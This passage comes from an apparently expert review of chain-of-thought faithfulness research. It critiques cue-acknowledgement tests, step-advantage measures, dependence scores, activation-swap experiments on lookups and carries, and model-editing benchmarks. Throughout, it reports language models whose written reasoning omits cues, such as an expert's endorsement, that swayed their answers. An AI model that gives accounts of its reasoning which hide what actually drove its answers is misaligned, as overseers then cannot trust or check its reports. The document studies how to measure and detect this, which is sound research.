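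The two smaller distilled models, by contrast, often produced chains that raised their confidence in the cued answer without acknowledging the cue. Confidence followed a similar curve in chains that did acknowledge it. In the reasoning models, confidence in the cued answer generally started high and stayed high, even when the chain acknowledged using the cue.

The next table shows how often four of the models acknowledged a cue that had changed their answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjusted the rates for switches that would have happened by chance.

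| Model | Type | Metadata, common sense | Metadata, science | Professor, common sense | Professor, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 1% | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 72% | 33% | 42% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 2% | 0% | 42% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 41% | 17% | 33% | 43% |

The 7-billion-parameter distilled model relied heavily on its reasoning, but on commonsense questions it acknowledged the professor cue 42% of the time and the metadata cue only 2%. Influential reasoning is therefore often unfaithful, if faithfulness includes acknowledging a cue.

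But this experiment counts any chain of thought that acknowledges the cue as faithful. As in other hint tests, such a chain can still be false in other respects, and a chain that omits the cue may only be incomplete.

Chance may also account for some of the influential chains that counted as unfaithful. The distilled models sampled their responses, so a model could have switched to the cued option by chance. The adjustment corrects the overall rate for this but can't identify which switches were due to chance. In those cases, the chain could have led the model to its answer without any influence from the cue, so it would have had nothing to acknowledge. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also present their curves as averages, so their results are better evidence that influence and acknowledgement can occur separately than of how often they do.

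### When no single step matters

Du and colleagues ran a similar experiment using their advantage measure, the change a step makes to the chance that the model will end with the same answer. They took 100 posts in which people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts where readers had agreed most clearly that the writer was. Qwen3-1.7B judged each post twice, once with an added sentence saying an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. Its verdict favored the writer in 37% of cases without that sentence and 95% with it.

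With the cue, the share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. The drop was similar for the 37 posts on which the model had already agreed with the expert, so it wasn't limited to cases where the cue reversed the answer. In the five cases where the model didn't follow the cue, the results with and without it were similar, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

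A chain of thought can mention a cue without any of its steps measurably affecting the answer. In one response, the model considered a man who had insulted a colleague to stop her unwanted advances. It discussed his intentions at length, noted that the expert thought he was not in the wrong, and wrote that the answer would therefore be B. It then added its own argument for B. In a hint test, the sentence about the expert would probably count as an acknowledgement. But the chance of B was close to 100% throughout, so neither that sentence nor any other step had a measurable effect.

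Du and colleagues call such chains "uninformative", but the model may still have needed them. Their Boolean example showed that a step can be necessary and still have no advantage, because the model goes on reasoning from each point and would reach the same answer anyway.

This also affects how to read one of Du and colleagues' results on mathematics. They measured the share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from every step, including the first. Switching on the model's thinking mode raised this share from 24% to 61%. The estimate at the first step includes all the reasoning the model would go on to write, so the increase shows that the model became more reliable. It doesn't show that the model no longer needed to reason, although Du and colleagues conclude that thinking makes more problems "effectively solved before the response begins".

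### Finding influential steps by reading

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences express doubt and suggest where to look, but only the second changed the chance of reaching the final answer. It exposed a wrong sign and, as described earlier, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

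Du and colleagues used four language models as judges to test whether a reader could generally tell such steps apart. The judges received the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step at a time, and estimated the step's advantage. Qwen3-1.7B generated the responses without thinking mode, on 180 problems from six mathematics datasets. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential.

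Du and colleagues scored the judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a judge ranks the consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a judge that knew every step's true advantage would score less than 1, because the labels come from a limited number of sampled continuations. They estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by splitting each step's continuations in half and measuring how well one half predicted the labels computed from the other. The best judge scored 0.065 on responses from five of the datasets and 0.080 on the sixth.

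The judges did badly whether the response's final answer was right or wrong. At most 19% of the steps they ranked highest were consequential in responses with wrong answers, and at most 15% in responses with right answers.

Du and colleagues then trained the same four models on the measured probabilities from most of the responses to five datasets. They tested these trained models, which they call critics, on the remaining responses and on the sixth dataset. The ranges in the table cover all the critics and both tests.

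| Final answer | Critics' score | Noise ceiling | Precision in the critics' top 0.5% of steps | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.18–0.32 | About 0.6 | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–29% | 56–72% |

When the model's answer was wrong, the critics' most confident choices were about as good as possible given the noise, but they were much worse when the answer was right. Du and colleagues accept that this difference may be partly spurious. In wrong responses, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. They suggest that without thinking mode, the model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of reaching it step by step. If so, critics could do well on wrong answers without understanding the reasoning.

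A chain of thought seldom includes claims about which steps mattered more than others, so it isn't necessarily unfaithful when a reader can't find the influential ones. Advantage also depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the chain doesn't show. But the results are a reason not to use a language model to judge from a chain which steps influenced the answer, especially when the answer is right.

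### Dependence between steps

The wording of a step in a reasoning chain can also imply which earlier steps it uses. For example, the phrase "multiplying these two results" in the third step implies that it uses two earlier results. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares this implied dependence with the dependence in the model's behaviour.

Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, first reads the finished solution. For each step and for the final answer, it lists the smallest group of earlier steps from which it follows, given the problem. Suppose a bank's model writes that an applicant's debt is low, that her job is steady and that she has lived at her address for ten years, and then concludes that she meets both requirements. The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so they are its support. If removing the address step changes the model's prediction of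 the conclusion, the model depends on something its stated reasoning doesn't explain.

Let $q$ be the problem, $a_{<i}$ all the steps before step $i$, $\sigma_i$ the supporting steps among them, and $a_{i,<t}$ the part of step $i$ that comes before its $t$-th token. Each $p$ is the model's prediction of the next token:

$$D_{1,i} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid q, a_{<i}, a_{i,<t}) \;\|\; p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_i, a_{i,<t})\,\big],$$

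$$D_{2,i} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma_i, a_{i,<t}) \;\|\; p(\cdot \mid q, a_{i,<t})\,\big].$$

$D_{1,i}$ measures how much the predictions change when the model loses every earlier step except the supporting ones. $D_{2,i}$ measures how much they change when the model loses the supporting steps too. The unfaithfulness of step $i$ is $D_{1,i}/(D_{1,i}+D_{2,i})$, the share of its dependence that goes beyond what the text implies. If $D_{1,i}$ is 2 and $D_{2,i}$ is 8, the score is 20%. To score a whole response, Liu and colleagues add up each quantity over the steps and the final answer before computing the ratio.

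The measure was checked by adding private notes to the prompt and telling the model not to mention them. One note said that an expert had endorsed a certain answer, the same one the model had originally given. Another outlined the goals of the steps in the model's original solution. The table gives the scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

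| Dataset | Part scored | No note | Expert's answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole response | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole response | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole response | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

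Without a note, 18% to 26% of the dependence in a whole response went beyond what the text implied, compared with 3% to 5% at the final answer. The expert's answer raised the score at the final answer, while the outline raised it mostly in the response as a whole. Liu and colleagues had predicted this pattern and take it as evidence that the measure can locate hidden influences.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. The notes are in the prompt, and both predictions in each comparison are conditioned on the prompt, so the measure doesn't directly detect a path from the note to the answer. The score could rise because the supporting steps add less once the prompt contains the answer. Suppose $D_1$ at the final answer is 0.3 and $D_2$ is 9.7, a score of 3%. If the note lowers $D_2$ to 5.7 and leaves $D_1$ unchanged, the score rises to 5%, although the final answer depends no more than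 before on steps outside its support.

A whole response can also get a high score for reasons other than unfaithfulness. The model predicts wording as well as conclusions, so an earlier step that introduced a symbol or phrase may affect the wording of a later step without being a hidden reason for it. The gaps left by removing steps may also change the predictions.

Format affected the scores more than the choice of reader did. Three language models used as readers largely agreed on which steps supported which, and their lists gave whole-response scores of 19% to 21% on MATH. When the model could write its reasoning in any format, the score rose to about 28% for whole responses and 9% for final answers. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing responses in the same format than for estimating how much a model leaves out.

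Liu and colleagues also found steps that fitted their support but didn't lead to the answer. They say a chain can be faithful but inefficient if the model really follows a detour. When they removed every step that didn't lead to the answer and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. An accurate record of the model's reasoning could include such a detour, even though the detour would probably score zero on a test of influence on the answer.

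### From dependence to procedure

Acknowledging a cue amounts to claiming that it influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues can check that claim because they inserted the cue, but their confidence curves don't show how the model used it. Similarly, the effects that Du and colleagues measured don't show how the model used a reasoning step. A step that raises the chance of an answer from 52% to 94% might supply a missing calculation, or it might only prompt the model to look again at an earlier step.

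Liu and colleagues come closest to testing a procedure claim. If a model writes that a step combines the results of steps 1 and 3, a low score is some evidence that the model used little else from the earlier reasoning. But the score doesn't show whether the model combined them as described.

Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 in writing: "6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9." The text implies that the 9 depends on the first sentence. This is true whether the model actually adds the carried 1 or combines a rough estimate of the sum with the final digit, 5, from the first sentence, much as Claude appeared to do internally.

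An experimenter could try to tell the two procedures apart by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" and leaving the 5 as it is. A model that adds the carry should then write 8, while one that relies on the estimate and the last digit should still write 9. The three studies measure how much an answer or a later step changes, without predicting the exact output, and both procedures could produce the same amount of change.

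## Tests that know which account should be true

A step of written reasoning can affect a model's answer through something other than its content. Writing "carry 1" might give the model a number to add, but it might also mark the model's place in the problem or keep the text in a format the model handles well. If an experimenter deletes the step and the answer changes, any of these could be the reason.

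In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had two versions of the language model Olmo-3 solve 100 addition problems. When the models answered immediately, they got 99% and 98% right. When they had to answer after being given two thirds of a written solution, they got only 17% to 22% right, and with a complete solution they got 89% to 96%. The models could do nearly all the sums with no written reasoning, even though a truncation test would make their answers appear to depend heavily on the last third of it. Dalton suggests that unfinished working can lead a model towards intermediate numbers, such as the result for a single column.

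Experimenters can get better evidence by replacing the step and predicting the new answer. For example, an interchange intervention can remove the carry from 36 + 59, and a model that uses the school method should then answer 85. If the swap only damaged the computation, and the model picked a two-digit number other than 95 at random, it would answer 85 about once in 89 tries.

Mistakes aren't random, though. People often forget a carry, and a disrupted model might also forget it and answer 85, even if nothing inside the model represents a carry. Running the swap in the other direction too helps, because a disrupted model seems less likely to add a carry that doesn't belong. Experimenters can also make a similar swap in the wrong place and count how often the predicted answer still appears.

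### Swapping one step of a lookup

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) built a task that allows such a prediction for every step. Each prompt lists facts about invented words, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. The model is asked to follow a chain of two to six links and write down each link as a step. Suppose the prompt says that the fep of Dralo is Grunkum, the mip of Grunkum is Tarvel, and the mip of Sobrin is Pelco. Asked for the mip of the fep of Dralo, the model should write "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Tarvel", and answer "Tarvel".

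A second prompt changes one fact, making Sobrin the fep of Dralo, and the model writes "Step 1: Sobrin". Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer) at "Sobrin". They then took the first prompt and the model's original text up to "Step 1: Grunkum", and replaced one layer's activations at "Grunkum" with the recorded ones. The text still contained "Grunkum", but if the model uses the content of step 1, it should continue as if step 1 were "Sobrin" and answer "Pelco".

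They compared this with three other changes. In the first, they put the recorded activations at a random position outside the steps. In the second, they edited the written word itself. In the third, they swapped the activations at the changed fact in the prompt and let the model write all its reasoning afresh. They regarded the third as a positive control, which would show the most that swapping could achieve. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

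| What the experimenters changed | Model gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| The written word | 88.2% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |

Most steps therefore mattered because of the word they contained, which no deletion-based measure could have shown. Even 11.3% is high for one particular invented word, perhaps because the copied activations carry some of their content into the wrong place. About a quarter of the steps were the last in their chain. The last step already states the answer, so for those steps the result shows only that the model copied it.

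#### Whether editing text overstates faithfulness

In 111 cases only the edited text produced the predicted answer, and in 14 cases only the swapped activations did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness by 11.4 percentage points and that researchers should treat its scores as upper bounds.

Their own positive control makes this doubtful. Swapping activations reached only 83% even when it changed the fact from which everything else followed, so the method evidently misses some cases. Text editing reached 88.2%, which is above the supposed maximum. Nearly half of the gap between the two tests could therefore come from the limits of swapping, with no exaggeration by text editing. (They also state that swaps at the steps achieved about 96% of the possible effect, but 76.9 is about 93% of 83.)

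A swap might fail for two reasons. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed one layer at a time, so later tokens could still pick up "Grunkum" from earlier layers. When two names had different numbers of tokens, their procedure copied only part of the name.

One objection to text editing is that the model might follow an altered step even though it had ignored the original and found the answer from the prompt. Swapping activations is open to the same objection, since it also makes the step conflict with the prompt. The objection that the model may simply be rereading its altered text is weaker, because rereading an earlier step is how that step would normally contribute to the answer.

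The gap was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text editing exaggerates most on easy problems, where people are most inclined to trust fluent reasoning. Swaps succeeded 75% to 79% of the time at every length, so text editing must have fallen from at least 95% to at most 86%. The same results would appear if text editing were accurate on the easy problems and swapping missed about a fifth of the cases. A positive control for each length could help decide between these readings, but the paper gives only one overall figure.

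A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave the predicted answer after 54.8% of swaps. The rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the model's written steps turn into mere narration as problems get harder. Some of the fall may instead come from cases where the model uses the swapped step but makes a mistake later. After a swap at the first of six steps, the model has to get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer, and it had solved fewer than half of the original problems in the required format.

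### Carries in Olmo-3

Dalton looked for the same kind of evidence in addition problems, where the school method specifies every carry. Olmo-3's developers have published the model at several points in its training, so Dalton could compare an early version trained on example responses, a second also trained on preferences between responses, and a final version also trained with rewards for correct answers.

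Dalton first blocked the models' attention to one part of the written working at a time, as Bogdan and colleagues had done. Each part's score was its largest average effect on the model's predictions for a later part or the answer. Statements that applied a carry scored higher in the second and final versions than in the early one, while restatements of the problem scored low in all three. Written reasoning raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The second version was 2.6 points less accurate with reasoning than without, though this difference could be due to chance. Training had made that version more sensitive to statements about carries without clearly making its reasoning more useful.

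The models then had to continue the working themselves while Dalton kept part of it blocked. Blocking a statement such as "The hundreds place is 2+4+1 (carry)" did little more damage than blocking a random one. The sentence before it often states the carry, so the model could still get it from there. Dalton then blocked both sentences. In the final version, this changed the digit in that column more often than blocking a random pair did. It also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so Dalton doesn't attribute the effect to the value of the carry alone.

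#### Attempts to swap the carry

Changing the carry inside the model would be a more direct test. A simple classifier could read the carry from the activations at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But a network can contain information without using it. When Dalton shifted the activations in the classifier's direction for the opposite carry, the models' preference for the predicted answer barely changed.

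Dalton then tried two kinds of swap, using pairs of problems in which a wrong carry should change only one digit. For example, 2314 + 1523 is 3837, with no carry into the tens column. If a swap makes the model act as though there were a carry, it should answer 3847. Any other change counts as a failure, even if the tens digit becomes 4 but the hundreds digit also changes.

The first method, distributed alignment search, learns from example pairs which part of an activation to swap. On 64 new pairs, its swaps produced the complete predicted answer once in the early version (1.6%) and eight times in the final one (12.5%). The swapped part covered about half of the activation's dimensions, so the swaps can't have failed because they were too small. The second method copied the full activations for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. It never produced the complete predicted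 answer in 64 pairs, and it favoured the predicted digit only 42.2% of the time.

The results are compatible with Olmo-3 not using carries, in which case its written "carry 1" would misdescribe how it adds, but they don't give much reason to prefer that explanation over others. Dalton is cautious because the model may spread the carry over more tokens or layers than the swaps covered, or represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate. The search may also have settled on a poor solution or been run in the wrong place. If the carry was still available elsewhere in the written working, the model might also have recovered from the swap, as it seems to have done when Dalton blocked a single sentence.

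### When a swap copies something else

We could learn more from failures like these if the same methods had found variables that models do use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the methods have done so in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of examining the internals of language models. They hypothesized that a model answering a multiple-choice question first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter.

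To test this, they took pairs of questions that differed in both the position and the letter of the correct option. Suppose the correct option is third in the original question, and first in the other question, where it is labelled K. If a swap copies the position, the model should output the letter of the first option in the original question. If it copies the letter, the model should output K. In the best layer of each of three models, swaps using distributed alignment search gave the answer expected from copying the position in 91% to 100% of cases on simple questions about colours, averaged over several kinds of pairs. The general approach can therefore succeed, at least for this sort of variable.

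It did much worse on carries in two-digit addition, where the best score by any method was 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance.

Even the 65% is probably misleading. Half of the test pairs differed in the carry but had the same tens digits in the numbers being added and the same last digit in the answer. The other half were random. The table shows one example of each kind, with the answers that two different swaps would produce.

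| Original sum | Source of the swap | Prediction if it copies the carry | Prediction if it copies the answer's tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

In the first row, both swaps give 82, so an experimenter looking for the carry would see the predicted answer even if the swap had only copied an 8 into the tens place. In the second row, the two swaps give different answers. In Llama, swaps in the middle layers seemed to work well on pairs of the first kind, but Mueller and colleagues report a "total failure" on random pairs. They think the swaps had probably been copying the tens digit.

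On the benchmark's mixture of pairs, a swap that always copied the tens digit would score at least 50%. A swap that did nothing would score about 25%, because half of the random pairs have the same carry in both sums and so require no change.

The swap from 32 + 54 into 36 + 59, described earlier as a test of the school method, has the same flaw. The source's sum is 86, so copying its tens digit would also turn 95 into 85. Taking the activations from 12 + 24 would be better, because copying the carry would still give 85, while copying the tens digit would give 35.

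Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's task leaves a similar doubt. They took the activations at "Sobrin" from a run in which the answer was "Pelco". If those activations already contained "Pelco", the swap would produce the predicted answer without any further lookup from "Sobrin", so getting that answer doesn't rule this explanation out. A source prompt in which "Sobrin" led to some other word would settle this. The doubt isn't very serious, since the swaps worked best in the early layers, where an activation probably represents little beyond the word itself.

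### Specific effects without a predicted answer

Some experiments on internal concepts have careful controls but don't predict a new answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model relies on the same concepts when it answers directly as when it answers after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into many separate features, treated each feature as a concept, and recorded which features were active at the point of answering in each case. Then they removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

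They ran several controls on five models and four sets of questions. Removing the same number of features that were active in only one of the two runs had almost no effect, even when they chose features whose removal altered the activations by a similar amount. Removing extra features along with the shared ones added almost nothing. The fall was therefore specific to the shared features, and those features accounted for nearly all of it.

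These controls answer the objection that any damage of that size would lower the probability, but they don't show what the shared features contribute to the answer. One of the questions describes the decline of Chinese folk art and asks what follows, and the model answers that folk culture needs protection. Suppose a shared feature represents endangered traditions, and removing it lowers the probability of that answer. The model might have used this concept as its reason, or it might have needed the concept only to understand the question. Wang and colleagues also report checks that the shared features don't merely identify the answer or appear on every input, but neither check would distinguish between these two possibilities.

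The experimenters could separate them by replacing the shared features with those from another question and predicting the new answer, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped Texas for California.

The study shows that overlap in concepts is a poor substitute for testing their effects. Among cases with more than the median overlap, 54% had an effect above the median, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also found that important concepts don't always appear in the written reasoning. In the folk-art example, the shared features included one for Chinese names written in Latin letters and another for translated exam questions. A chain of thought about the decline of folk art could leave these out without misleading anyone, so omitting an important feature isn't always a failure of faithfulness.

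### Editing models to create known reasons

Researchers can also give a model a known reason for its answer, then check whether a faithfulness test identifies the explanation that states that reason. Zaman and Srivastava do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, with a framework they call Causal Diagnosticity.

For example, they make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. For both copies, the answer to whether Rihanna is a singer should be no. For the first copy, "No, she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation and "No, she is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one. A metric gets one point for each pair in which it scores the faithful explanation higher and half a point for a tie, so random scoring would average 50%.

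They built four sets of questions this way, covering fact checking, analogy completion, object counting and multi-step reasoning. They wrote most of the explanations to match the edits, because the models' own explanations often failed to reflect them. The table gives the results for metrics that treat the explanation as a chain of thought. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B.

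| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the text with dots | 82.8%, 89.3% | 56.1%, 81.0% | 63.0%, 84.3% | 68.2%, 58.5% |
| Truncate the text | 75.6%, 83.8% | 53.4%, 85.9% | 56.6%, 72.4% | 46.8%, 43.5% |
| Insert a mistake | 53.4%, 42.7% | 59.0%, 63.9% | 61.4%, 57.9% | 54.2%, 40.2% |
| Paraphrase the text | 55.6%, 52.5% | 53.5%, 43.0% | 42.5%, 38.5% | 44.8%, 52.5% |
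| Compare input attributions | 55.9%, 59.8% | 31.8%, 93.9% | 53.9%, 50.6% | 44.2%, 48.8% |

(The last metric checks whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation. Paraphrasing counts against an explanation if it changes the prediction, since the meaning should stay the same.)

Replacing the text with dots did best overall and was the only method that reliably beat chance on all four tasks with both models. This gives some support to the view that influence indicates faithfulness, because removing the explanation usually lowered the probability of the answer more when the explanation matched a reason the model had.

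The result depends on measuring the size of that fall. When Zaman and Srivastava checked only whether the answer changed, the dots test's score for Qwen on the fact questions dropped from 82.8% to exactly 50%. Across the four tests that alter the text and all four tasks, Qwen's yes-or-no scores ranged from 44.4% to 57.1%. Many published tests use such yes-or-no scores. They may be useful for comparing large groups of explanations, but they could rarely show which of two explanations was true.

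Simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer, scored between 49.9% and 51.2%. This was almost inevitable because both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, so they help with the prediction about equally. Mayne and colleagues' version, which uses predictions about a changed case, might do better. Someone who had read that Rihanna was a researcher could predict a different answer to the question of whether she was a lawyer.

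#### Whether the edits give a reliable ground truth

All these scores assume that the edit worked and that the edited fact was the model's reason for its answer. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the new fact in the prompt. To check the edits, they measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact questions, but less than half the time on the analogies, perhaps because the models resisted false statements about well-known capital cities.

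The analogy scores are therefore hard to interpret. Comparing input attributions picked the explanation labeled faithful 93.9% of the time for Gemma and 31.8% for Qwen. If the labels are often wrong, a low score may reflect faithfulness more accurately than a high one.

The check is also fairly weak. If the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, an explanation that repeats those words is easy to predict, whether or not the model used them to answer.

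For some of the questions, the answers can give better evidence of whether the edit had an effect. An unedited model that knows Rihanna is a singer would say yes, so if an edited model says no, the edit has evidently changed something. This check doesn't work for the counting questions, such as how many of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit are fruits. A model would say two if it ignored the edit, but also if it now believed that the countertop is a fruit and the grape is furniture. Zaman and Srivastava kept the answer the same so that the explanations would differ only in their reasons, but as a result the answer can't show whether the model adopted the new reason.

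They repeated three of the tasks with a method that changes the model's parameters instead of the prompt. By the predictability check, this method worked better on analogies and counting but much worse on the fact questions. The metrics' average scores changed significantly only on the fact questions. This gives some support to the overall ranking but doesn't make the individual labels reliable.

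The fact questions come closest to a known ground truth, and two measures of influence did well on them. But the edit establishes only which fact the model relied on, not how the model used it. A metric that always ranked explanations containing facts the model accepted above the others would score perfectly, even if it couldn't distinguish a true account of the model's steps from a false one.

To test whether an explanation correctly describes a model's procedure, researchers need a model whose procedure they already know. Mueller and colleagues trained one to use a known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". They then tested how well importance scores ranked the circuit's connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring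 the exact effect of swapping each connection scored only 0.28, possibly because they ran this slow method on fewer examples.

A method with a perfect score would identify the right connections without showing what they compute. But researchers could also use a model like this to test metrics for written explanations. They could write one explanation that describes the circuit correctly and another that names the same parts but misstates what they do, then check which one each metric scores higher.
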